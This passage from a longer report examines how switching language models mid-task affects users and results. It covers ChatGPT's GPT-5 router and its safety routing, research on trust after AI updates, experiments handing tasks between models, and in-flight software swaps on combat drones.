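Before GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT's paying users picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system that replaced this menu with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" version.

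According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals can be misleading. For example, if people prefer a quick, confident answer that is wrong, the router learns to keep choosing the fast model.

The launch also changed models in the middle of people's work. According to release notes quoted in Willison (2025), *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, so chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5 and chats with o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking. There was no notice period, so a novelist halfway through a chapter could return to the same conversation and find a different model. The new model might also mishandle the existing work, even if the novelist knew about the switch.

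### The first day

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that "the autoswitcher broke" for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the same post, reproduced by Willison (2025), he promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to show more clearly which one was answering.

Fortune (2025) reports that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. The bad answers they got probably came from the fast model, in response to questions meant for the reasoning model. But nothing on the screen showed whether the router was broken or the model was bad, so anyone who assumed there was only one model would naturally conclude that GPT-5 was weak.

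OpenAI brought back manual choices within a week. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes the three modes, and Altman expected most users to want Auto. GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users, and a switch in the settings restored several other old models. Users could also hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written a reply. The button was close to where they were looking, but only users who already suspected a change would think to check it.

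### Dislike and confusion

Much of the anger was about losing GPT-4o. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. This user knew which model they had lost. Expert users had a different problem, according to Willison, because automatic selection made ChatGPT's responses "much less predictable".

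One way to tell confusion from dislike is to ask whether a clear label on every reply would have solved the problem. A label would have helped someone who thought a single model was answering everything, but not the Reddit user, who wanted the old model back.

By this test, many of the loudest protests are evidence of dislike. When OpenAI held a question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical of the company's model policy and safety rules. Those commenters chose to take part and were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. There is less evidence of confusion. Fortune gives no figure for how many users thought GPT-5 was one model, and Altman's post confirms that quality fell but doesn't show what people concluded from it.

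Dislike of a new model still matters, because people can have good reasons for preferring an older one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give people at least several months to switch models. A notice period would have spared the Reddit user a shock, but it would not help anyone tell which model wrote a particular reply.

### The case for letting software choose

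OpenAI argued that the router would save users from having to choose the "right" model themselves. This was a reasonable aim, since a newcomer can't tell from names like "o3" and "4o" which model is better at algebra. Willison calls the old menu "notoriously bad" and notes that many people stayed with GPT-4o, by then a year old, and missed the improvements since. A router at least bases its choice on the request, whereas someone who never opens the menu gets the default model every time.

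Routing also saves computing power, since a question about the capital of Peru does not need a reasoning model. Experts told Fortune that routing could be the future of AI as models need more resources. But the provider saves money whenever the router picks the cheaper model, and users who can't see the choice have no way to judge whether it was made for their benefit or the provider's.

Some experts preferred to bypass the router. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, recommended selecting Thinking manually or adding words like "think harder" to the prompt. His advice is good for people who know that their question is hard, but it doesn't show that the router served average users badly, because they might not have chosen a model themselves.

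Platformer recommends giving users control and, where that isn't possible, telling them what is happening. Users would have both control and information if they could see and undo the automatic choice.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began using the router for safety. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". The company reported that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

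Later that month, paying users complained that ChatGPT was secretly overriding their choice of model. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models mid-chat for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder points out that these topics are broader than the "acute distress" described in the earlier announcement.

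Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not very clear when a switch happened. A label would have fixed the confusion about switches, but users still could not have turned the routing off.

A switch that lasts for one message is especially hard to notice. Suppose someone mentions a bereavement while asking GPT-4o for help with a speech. One reply is unusually cautious, and the next sounds normal again. The user may conclude that GPT-4o is inconsistent. Asking which model is active may not help, because the question is a new message. If the router sends it to GPT-4o, the answer may correctly be GPT-4o even though another model wrote the cautious reply. Turley's statement did not address this. Labelling each reply with the model that wrote it would avoid the problem.

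There is still a good case for overriding the user here, because a person in crisis is unlikely to open a menu and pick the model that handles crises best. That doesn't justify hiding the switch, although OpenAI would have to word a notice carefully so that it didn't feel like a rejection.

Improving the default model is another way to protect these users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with mental health experts led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. This figure describes an updated default model, so it is evidence for better training rather than for routing.

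### Learning the wrong lesson

People who don't know that the model has changed will attribute the new model's behaviour to the old one. In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model answers 95 per cent of a lawyer's questions correctly and a fast model answers 75 per cent correctly. If a hidden router sends half the questions to each, the lawyer sees one assistant that is right 85 per cent of the time, and so trusts the reasoning model too little and the fast model too much. With more experience, the lawyer becomes more confident in the 85 per cent figure, even though it is wrong for both models.

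Hidden routing also makes mistakes look random. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that people learned where an AI adviser fails better when its mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as "always wrong about small circles", and when the pattern had no exceptions. Suppose ChatGPT's fast model always misreads tables and its reasoning model never does. A user who can't see which model is answering will find that ChatGPT sometimes misreads tables, but can't learn when to expect it, even though each model is consistent.

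These experiments may overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who weren't trying. That probably also removed some who were trying but never worked out the pattern.

### When a more accurate adviser makes the team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same researchers, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, tested what happens when an adviser changes partway through a job. Online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object on an assembly line as defective or not. The player could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average, and players could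 make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the errors kept the same pattern. For another, the new version made errors only where the old one had. For a third, it made errors in new places. Players in the third group did worse than players who received no update, even though the updated adviser was more accurate. Updates that introduced no new errors improved results.

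The researchers measured this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the updated version still gets right everything the old version got right. The example below uses the game's real payments but invented objects. Out of 100 objects, the old Marvin is wrong about 20 blue squares. A player who has learned this computes the answer for blue squares, accepts Marvin's answer for everything else, and keeps doing so after the update.

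| Version of Marvin | Wrong about | Accuracy | Compatibility | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 blue squares | 80% | – | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 15 of those blue squares | 85% | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update | 15 red circles | 85% | 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 | $0.20 |

With the incompatible update, the player accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, earning $2.60 and losing $2.40. The player also wastes effort on blue squares, which Marvin now gets right.

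The loss shrinks as the player learns the new pattern. A player who had learned it fully would earn $3.40 per 100 objects, 20 cents more than before the update. But even if learning it took just 20 objects, the player would lose about 60 cents while learning and need another 300 objects to earn it back. The experiment ended 75 rounds after the update, so it shows only that an incompatible update can hurt at first. The new error pattern also depended on three features instead of two, which made it harder to learn.

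Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained simple programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then retrained them on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility between the old and new versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right.

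As a remedy, they proposed an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version handled correctly. A modest penalty often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method to fit individual users, since a new error does little harm to someone who never trusted the AI on that kind of case.

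This work is now old, and Marvin was much simpler than a chatbot. Many requests to ChatGPT have no single right answer, so nobody can calculate a compatibility score for them. Chat errors also usually do less harm, relative to the benefit of a good answer, than a wrong label did in the game. But Marvin's players learned at once whether they had been right to trust it. Chatbot users often don't find out, so relearning when to trust the model could take them much longer.

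### Do people notice?

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice when a chatbot's model changes and adjust their trust. In August 2025, many users noticed that answers had got worse, but those who thought GPT-5 was one model could not have identified the cause. In June 2026, Digital Today reported that users believed they had detected a new model inside ChatGPT before its release. Such reports show that some people watch for changes, but not how often they are right, because people who suspect a change that never happened rarely learn that they were wrong.

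A proper test would silently change the model for some participants, leave it alone for others, and ask everyone whether it had changed. If 60 per cent of the first group said yes, but so did 50 per cent of the second, their d′ (the score from the Air Force section that is zero for guessing) would be only about 0.25.

The researchers should also count how often participants check the answers before and after the change. People can notice a change and still rely on their old expectations, as the air traffic controller at Prestwick did.

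### Choosing a model in late 2026

OpenAI scaled back automatic switching between fast and reasoning models in stages. Free and low-cost Go users lost it in December 2025, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents as a way to save money. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*, OpenAI made the main menu a choice of Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved automatic switching to a separate settings panel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still warned that a switch from Instant to Thinking might leave no visible trace if the reasoning was brief.

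On 14 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* the end of this switching for the Plus and Pro plans. It gave no reason, so the announcement is not evidence that routing had confused people.

Paying users now use a slider to set how long the model thinks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, while the Pro level uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) had said that more thinking should not feel "like you're switching to a different model". This consistency should make mode errors less likely, because what users learn at one level is more likely to hold at the next. But if OpenAI also gives different models the same tone, users will lose one of the few clues that the model has changed.

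Some automatic changes remain.

| What causes the change | Whom it affects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A safety concern | Plus and Pro users, among others | ChatGPT can switch automatically |
| Reaching the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan | GPT-5.6 Thinking takes over at the Medium level |
| A new release | Paying users who had selected "Latest" | GPT-6 takes over at the same level |
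| A hard question asked in Instant | Business users with a certain setting on | ChatGPT thinks for longer |

The usage limit is the most likely of these to interrupt a long task. An analyst who has used GPT-6 Pro all afternoon could end up writing the last part of a report with an older model that thinks less, and should check that part more carefully.

Users may struggle to learn which model they have, even if they read OpenAI's documentation carefully. According to the release notes, Free and Go users would start to get GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, but the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them, probably because the rollout was unfinished.

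Old habits can also cause mode errors. In 2025, users learned that typing "think hard about this" could switch ChatGPT to its reasoning model. On the Plus and Pro plans, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level. Someone who types it in Instant before asking about a drug interaction may believe ChatGPT checked more thoroughly than it did.

Switching between accounts makes the mistake easier to make. Since 30 October, ChatGPT's phone apps have let people stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them. A person with a Plus account at home and a Business account at work may therefore find that ChatGPT thinks longer automatically in one account but only when told to in the other.

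## Experiments that hand a task from one language model to another

When ChatGPT switches models during a conversation, the new model has to continue from text another model wrote. In 2026, a group from the British bank NatWest and University College London and another from Amazon's cloud business tested how well language models do this. They found that a switch often changes the quality of the result, sometimes for the better. They also found that when a cheap coding agent struggles, starting again with a stronger model usually works better than having it continue the cheap agent's work. Programs ran and scored the tasks without any users, so the results can't show whether a person would have noticed the switch.

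### What the incoming model receives

A chatbot's software normally sends the model the whole transcript each time the user writes something. To change models, the software sends the transcript to a different model, which receives the user's messages and the old model's replies. If the old model was working as an agent, the new one also receives the commands the old model ran and their results, and any files the old model edited are still on the disk.

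The new model usually doesn't receive the old model's internal state or its hidden reasoning. The internal state is the set of numbers the old model computed while reading the transcript. Without it, the new model has to read the whole transcript and compute its own. Hidden reasoning is text that many models write before they reply, and the software may or may not remove it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) removed it when they switched models in ordinary conversations but passed it on when they switched during web searches.

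The new model can mistake an earlier guess for a settled fact, because the transcript usually presents all earlier replies as the assistant's own unless someone adds a notice that another model wrote them. The reasons for a decision may also be missing. Suppose an agent considers three possible causes of a bug, rules out two for weak reasons and starts editing the date parser. If only the edit survives the handoff, the new model may keep working on the parser and never consider the other causes.

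### Nine models and a switch at the last turn

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how performance changes when a second model takes over from the first for the last reply of a conversation. They used nine models, including several each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They paired each model with every model, including itself, which gave 81 combinations, 72 of them with a switch. They ran each combination on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

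In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. The researchers scored the last answer by F1, which here measures how closely its words match a reference answer (1 is a perfect match). In Multi-IF, the user gives instructions in three rounds, and each round adds requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. An episode succeeds only if the model has met all the requirements by the third round.

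The researchers compared each switch with a no-switch baseline, in which the finisher wrote the whole conversation:

switch effect = (average score when A starts and B finishes) − (average score when B does both)

For example, when GPT-5-nano started a CoQA conversation and DeepSeek-v3.2 finished it, the average score was 0.730. DeepSeek averaged 0.774 when it wrote everything, so the switch effect was −0.044 (published as −0.045 because of rounding). The difference was significant at the 99 per cent level, even though each average is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Both averages come from the same 200 episodes, so hard episodes lower both, and the difference is much more certain than either average.

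This baseline shows whether DeepSeek would have done better with a transcript of its own. A user in the middle of a conversation, however, has to decide whether to switch or stay. GPT-5-nano scored 0.689 when it wrote everything, so switching to DeepSeek would have raised the score by about 0.04 even though the switch effect was negative.

| Benchmark | Starter and finisher | Starter alone | With the switch | Finisher alone |
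|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano, then DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash, then GPT-5-nano | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5, then GPT-5-nano | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-mini, then Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4% | 43.9% | 50.0% |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.3% | 35.4% | 42.9% |

The third row shows the largest gain in the study. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose by 13 points when Claude Sonnet had written the earlier replies, but a user who stayed with Claude Sonnet would have done just as well. Part of the gain comes from Claude Sonnet's replies, because the Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the starter met the earlier requirements.

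Of the 72 switches, 16 had a significant effect at the 95 per cent level on CoQA, and 18 did on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce three or four on each benchmark. Switching therefore affects performance, but most switches had no clear effect, and a few of the significant results are probably due to chance.

### Why the order of the models matters

DeepSeek scored lower when it continued from GPT-5-nano's replies, but GPT-5-nano's score barely changed when it continued from DeepSeek's. The effect of a switch depends on what the starter leaves in the transcript and how much the finisher relies on it, and a model can be good at one role and bad at the other. DeepSeek could have avoided the loss, since it still had the CoQA passage. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that finishers sometimes treat earlier answers as settled, for example about which person a question refers to, instead of checking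 them against the passage.

Adding a number for the starter's influence to a number for the finisher's susceptibility predicted much of a switch's effect. This explained 70 per cent of the variation between switches on CoQA and 74 per cent on Multi-IF. Starters' influence correlated moderately between the two benchmarks, at about 0.6, but finishers' susceptibility correlated only weakly, at about 0.2. With only nine models, even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance. A company that plans to use a model as a fallback should therefore test it on each kind of work it may take over.

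Susceptibility also partly reflects how weak a model is at the task. The three models with the lowest success rates on Multi-IF when working alone gained the most, on average, from another model's transcript, because almost any other model would have written a better one.

Switches within the GPT-5 family had little effect on CoQA (between −0.005 and +0.013, none significant). The researchers think that models in one family share conventions, which reduces the mismatch. This is plausible, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 were barely affected by any starting model, including those from other companies, so they may cope well with taking over from any model. On Multi-IF, switches within the family had effects from −4.5 to +10.6 points, so a shared brand name is weak evidence that a switch is safe.

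The finisher wrote only one reply in this study, so it had no chance to correct an inherited mistake later or make it worse. The researchers recommend recording which model wrote each reply, and suggest replaying old conversations through a replacement model before deploying it.

### Switching coding agents partway through a bug fix

Ganz and colleagues studied much longer jobs. Their agents tried to fix real bugs in open-source software, using the 500 tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and automatic tests decided whether each fix worked. They paired a cheap model with a stronger, more expensive one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

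The experiments switched models at seven points, from early in a run to about the middle of a typical one. For example, when Haiku started a medium-difficulty task, the switch came between steps 35 and 66. Runs that ended before the switch did not count. The table shows average results for runs that began with the cheap model. In every handoff, the stronger model kept the files that the cheap one had edited.

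| What happens next | Claude: tasks solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: tasks solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap model finishes | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| The stronger model gets the full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| It gets a summary by the cheap model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| It gets a summary it wrote itself | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
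| It gets only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| It restarts from the original task | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Opus alone solved 79.2 per cent of these tasks for $0.72 each, and Sol alone solved 83.7 per cent for $0.47. A raw handoff, which passes on the full transcript, gained less than half of the stronger model's advantage in both families. For Claude, it also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the beginning. Restarting was cheaper and better, even including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work. The researchers combined the costs of runs they already had instead of running the restarts separately. This is fair because a restart discards everything the cheap model did.

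The raw handoff was expensive because an agent rereads the transcript at every step. Haiku took about 80 steps to finish a task, compared with 31 for Opus, so it left a long transcript for the more expensive Opus to reread. Each Opus step after a raw handoff cost 2.2 times as much as a step after a handoff with Haiku's summary. Luna averaged 14 steps and cost about an eighth as much as Sol, so a raw handoff between them still cost less than using Sol throughout.

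Waiting longer before the switch made a raw handoff worse. Opus solved 73.1 per cent of the tasks at $1.38 each when Haiku handed over early, but 66.4 per cent at $1.78 when Haiku handed over later. The success rate fell partly because the tasks still unfinished at the later switch were harder. But the share of Opus's advantage that the handoff recovered also fell, from 57 to 39 per cent, and the GPT pair showed a similar fall.

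### What to pass on

Compared with a raw handoff, removing the transcript and keeping only the edited files raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT. The edits were the same in both cases, so the cheap model's transcript seems to have caused much of the harm. The cost of removing it is less clear. The main results give $0.81 per task for Claude, but a supplementary comparison on nearly the same tasks gives $0.94. A restart costs $0.90, so either option could be cheaper.

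Summaries saved money more reliably than they improved results. The cheap model's own summary cut the cost of a handoff by more than half for Claude and by a quarter for GPT. Claude solved 2.5 percentage points more of the tasks with the summary than with the raw transcript, but the difference for GPT was small enough to be due to chance.

Telling Opus about the switch made little difference. When the full transcript came with a notice that a different model had done the earlier work, Opus solved 70.5 per cent of tasks instead of 69.3, and the cost rose from $1.62 to $1.67. The notice did not identify possible problems in the earlier work or include an instruction to check it.

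When the strong model went first, by contrast, its full transcript was the best thing to pass on. Haiku solved 65.6 per cent of tasks when it inherited Opus's full transcript, but only 60.9 per cent when it got the edited files alone. Luna solved 81.0 per cent with Sol's transcript and 75.4 per cent without it. A strong model's transcript probably has fewer wrong turns than a weak model's and contains a sound plan that a weaker model can follow.

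In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that records of earlier work help even when the new model isn't weaker. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave a second agent either the files alone or the files plus some record of the earlier work. A record reduced the median number of actions and results in the rest of the run by 20 to 59 per cent. When Qwen took over from itself, the full transcript cut that number from 99 to 41 and raised the share of tasks solved from 46.4 to 52.5 per cent.

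This seems to contradict the finding that Opus and Sol did better without the transcript. The most likely explanation is that KC and Budathoki's models were all of similar size, so the new agent was rarely much stronger than the old one. They also instructed the new agent to treat the record as evidence to check, whereas in a raw handoff the new agent just carried on.

The overall share of tasks solved overstates the success of these takeovers, because at 61 of the 181 points the bug was already fixed and the new agent only had to avoid breaking the fix. At another 110, the work was unfinished but had not broken anything. The new agents solved 14 to 24 per cent of those from the files alone, and 24 to 28 per cent with the kind of record that suited them best.

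Records mattered especially after a failed test, because the files show what the old agent changed but not which test failed. A useful handoff note would therefore include the changed files, the last test result, and anything the old agent was unsure about. KC and Budathoki tried notes with fixed fields like these, and they worked about as well as free-form summaries. Both kinds of note were about a ninth as long as the full transcript prompt.

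### When the task arrives in pieces

The coding agents had the full task from the start, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 tasks, each split into 3 to 12 pieces, and revealed one piece per turn. The tasks included programming, database queries and maths. The new model received the full visible conversation.

| Who answers | Average score | Cost per task |
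|---|---|---|
| Haiku throughout | 62.1 | $0.015 |
| Haiku, then Opus | 74.2 | $0.056 |
| Opus, then Haiku | 67.1 | $0.046 |
| Opus throughout | 76.9 | $0.080 |

Here, switching to the stronger model recovered most of Opus's advantage and cost less than using Opus throughout, and therefore less than a restart. No model could complete one of these tasks before the last piece arrived, so it made sense to use the stronger model at the end.

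The best time to switch depended on the task. On tasks that required choosing the right software commands, Opus scored 70.5 when it took over from Haiku for only the last turn, the same as when it handled every turn, at about a third of the cost. On programming tasks, Opus scored 80 when it took over for the last turn, 88 when it took over after the first turn, and 92 when it handled every turn. When Opus took over at the last turn, it probably built on Haiku's code, including the mistakes.

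On 200 hard web research questions, switching from Luna to Sol recovered 96 per cent of Sol's advantage over Luna, but it cost more than discarding Luna's search and starting again. Starting from 23 steps of Luna's research saved Sol only three steps on average.

### Staying, handing over or starting again

The coding results allow a rough comparison of the options by what each extra solved task costs. A restart with Opus costs $0.50 more per task than letting Haiku finish and solves 18.5 points more of the tasks:

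$0.50 ÷ 0.185 ≈ $2.70 per extra task solved

By the same calculation, the best Claude summary costs about $3.15 per extra task solved, and a raw handoff about $14. For GPT, a restart costs $1.80, a summary about $2.10 and a raw handoff about $3.40. In both families, restarting was the most successful option and the cheapest per extra task. Restarting is worthwhile for a developer who values a working bug fix at more than about $3, though using the strong model from the beginning is better still.

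Ganz and colleagues describe moving from a strong model to a cheap one as a favourable compromise, but it looks less attractive when the saving is calculated per lost fix. Handing Opus's work to Haiku saved $0.34 per task but lowered the share of tasks solved by 10.2 percentage points, which works out to about $3.30 saved for each fix lost. For GPT, the figure was about $1.25. Few developers would give up a working fix to save $3.30, though the trade could make sense for thousands of low-value tasks.

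Handing over is better than restarting when much of the task arrives late, as in the split-up conversations. It may also be better on hard coding tasks, where Haiku's summaries made Opus cheaper than it was working alone, though this result rests on only about 24 tasks at each switch point. Sometimes a restart is impossible, because although the researchers could safely restore the original files, an agent that has already emailed customers or changed a live database can't take those actions back. A new model that starts from the original instructions might repeat those actions, so it needs a record of what has already happened.

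Staying with the current model makes sense when it is nearly finished or there is no reason to expect another to do better. The experiments can't show exactly when to stay, because the switches came at fixed points whether or not the agent was struggling. Real users mostly switch when they are unhappy with the results. A struggling agent's transcript probably contains more mistakes than average, which would make a raw handoff even less useful.

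The exact figures also depend on prices and on two pairs of models that newer models have since surpassed. The advice to consider a restart will probably still be useful after the $2.70 figure is out of date.

### Transferring the model's internal state

Rereading a long transcript takes time as well as money. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), Heo, Shafipour and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested a way to avoid rereading. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each piece of text in a cache. The researchers used mostly simple linear equations to convert one model's cache into a form that a related model could use.

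The experiment covered six pairs of models from three families. In four pairs, the new model kept 73 to 98 per cent of the accuracy it had when it read the text itself. In the other two, it kept only 42 to 44 per cent. With the best pair, converting the cache for a text of about 32,000 tokens took 0.28 seconds, compared with 7 seconds to read the text again.

The method makes a handoff faster but is unlikely to make it more accurate. It is meant to reproduce what the new model would have computed from the same transcript, so any mistakes in the transcript remain.

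### Two failures that can look the same

A bad result after a switch can come from the new model misreading the task it inherited or from the person misjudging the new model. Suppose an accountant asks an AI model to combine expense claims and mentions at the start that the amounts are in euros. The accountant then switches models, and the handoff summary leaves out the currency. The new model may misread the task by treating the amounts as dollars, and the accountant may misjudge the new model by not checking its totals because the old model always got them right.

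Either failure can happen without the other. A complete transcript would have prevented the currency error, but the new model might still be worse at adding long columns of figures. Or the accountant might check every total and catch the currency error in time. The result is worst when both failures happen together, because the new model makes a mistake in work the person has stopped checking.

The experiments in this section measure only the first failure. They help estimate some terms in the formula from the start of the report, such as the gain from choosing a better model and the loss from switching, but not e, the chance that the person makes a mode error.

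### Has anyone measured the people who switch?

No published experiment appears to have let people switch language models partway through a task and then measured their mode awareness or whether their trust was well calibrated, though a few studies come close.

Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, had ten people who used several AI models keep diaries for four days. Some switched in the middle of a task, for example from ChatGPT for ideas to Claude for polishing, and then had to explain their goals again. One participant still trusted Claude for writing because of a good first impression. Others stayed with a familiar model because it already had their background information. Participants described their trust in diaries and interviews, but the researchers did not compare that trust with how often each model was right.

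*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot conversations. Users settled quickly into fixed ways of phrasing requests, but those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment again. This suggests that people don't carry all their habits over to a new model. But the study compared separate conversations rather than switches within one, and chat logs can't show whether users trusted the new model too much.

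Other research concerns changes that users did not choose. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) examined whether people could tell when an AI system's underlying model had been updated without notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with the assembly-line adviser Marvin is still the clearest demonstration of this misplaced trust, but the researchers made the change, and Marvin was not a language model.

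Researchers could extend the silent-change test suggested for ChatGPT by also showing some participants a new name while the old model kept answering. If people checked their work differently when only the name changed, their beliefs about the models would be the cause. The researchers would need to control the models directly, since a commercial service may not keep them constant. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports signs that a different model or configuration answered under the name Sonnet 5 on six days in September 2026. Chat users could have discovered this only by asking the model about itself.

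## Combat aircraft that changed autonomy software in flight

The experiments with language models involved no users. Aircraft companies have since changed a jet's autonomy software in midair, with people watching, on at least five test flights between February 2025 and April 2026. The companies reported that the aircraft kept flying smoothly, but they published nothing about what the people watching understood. The flights are therefore good evidence that a swap can be safe for the aircraft, but much weaker evidence about whether a pilot directing it from another cockpit could predict what the new software will do.

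The US Air Force wants to be able to swap software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter's pilot will give a drone basic directions, and the drone's software will work out how to follow them.

### Why the aircraft keeps flying

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy software keeps the aircraft stable and safe, while mission autonomy software decides what it does to carry out its mission. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* calls the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat". A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), separates the two and defines how they connect. Any company that follows the standard can write mission software for any aircraft that follows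 it.

The mission software sends commands for a new heading, speed or altitude. The flight software carries out each command by moving the control surfaces and adjusting the engine, and it keeps making corrections. A swap replaces only the mission software. If the old version has sent the drone east at 25,000 feet and the new one takes two seconds to start, the flight software can hold that course and altitude in the meantime, much as an autopilot would.

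Executives quoted in the Breaking Defense article *Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* say this layering lets them change programs without disturbing the flight controls. They do not explain what the aircraft does during the switch.

At Nogales, switching consoles also changed which lever controlled the fuel valve. A-GRA should prevent that kind of accident even without a transfer interlock, if the engine's basic controls belong to the flight software.

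But a drone can fly smoothly to the wrong place. A software swap could change or lose parts of its mission, such as the edge of its patrol area, the aircraft it should follow, or what it should do if it loses contact. The Army's second Shadow drone crashed because an old command carried over when it should not have, and a CCA could get into similar trouble if an instruction failed to carry over.

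### Two swaps on the MQ-20

General Atomics made the first two swaps on its MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone it uses to test software for later aircraft. In February 2025, the MQ-20 took part in Orange Flag, a test exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It flew with the US government's autonomy software and switched in flight to a program from Shield AI, which makes an AI pilot called Hivemind.

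According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* (2025), the government software focused on air-to-air combat, while Shield AI's program handled the routine "safe administrative phases of flight". The swap went over a satellite link, which suggests that someone on the ground sent the command, but the company did not say who or what prompted it.

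The government also supplied an interface for controlling and monitoring its software. It is unclear whether this interface also covered Shield AI's program or showed that the software had changed.

TWZ's *MQ-20 Avenger Tests 'Hivemind' AI In Orange Flag Exercise* describes the government software as a Shield AI product, but it also quotes a General Atomics spokesman who treats the government software and the Shield AI product as separate programs. If the spokesman is right, experienced defence reporters confused the two programs even though they had the company's announcement to refer to. A pilot in combat would have much less time to tell them apart.

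The second swap came on 11 June 2025, during an exercise with several real and virtual aircraft. The MQ-20 worked with human commanders, intercepted two real aircraft and took a simulated missile shot at them. It also changed from the government software to Hivemind, which then flew a similar mission. General Atomics reports in *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down* (2025) that the change did not affect "aircraft stability or mission continuity", but it gives no measurements of either and again leaves out who commanded the swap.

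"Mission continuity" could mean that Hivemind continued an unfinished mission or that it began a new one without delay. The second meaning seems more likely, because Hivemind went on to fly a similar mission of its own.

### The same tests with two programs

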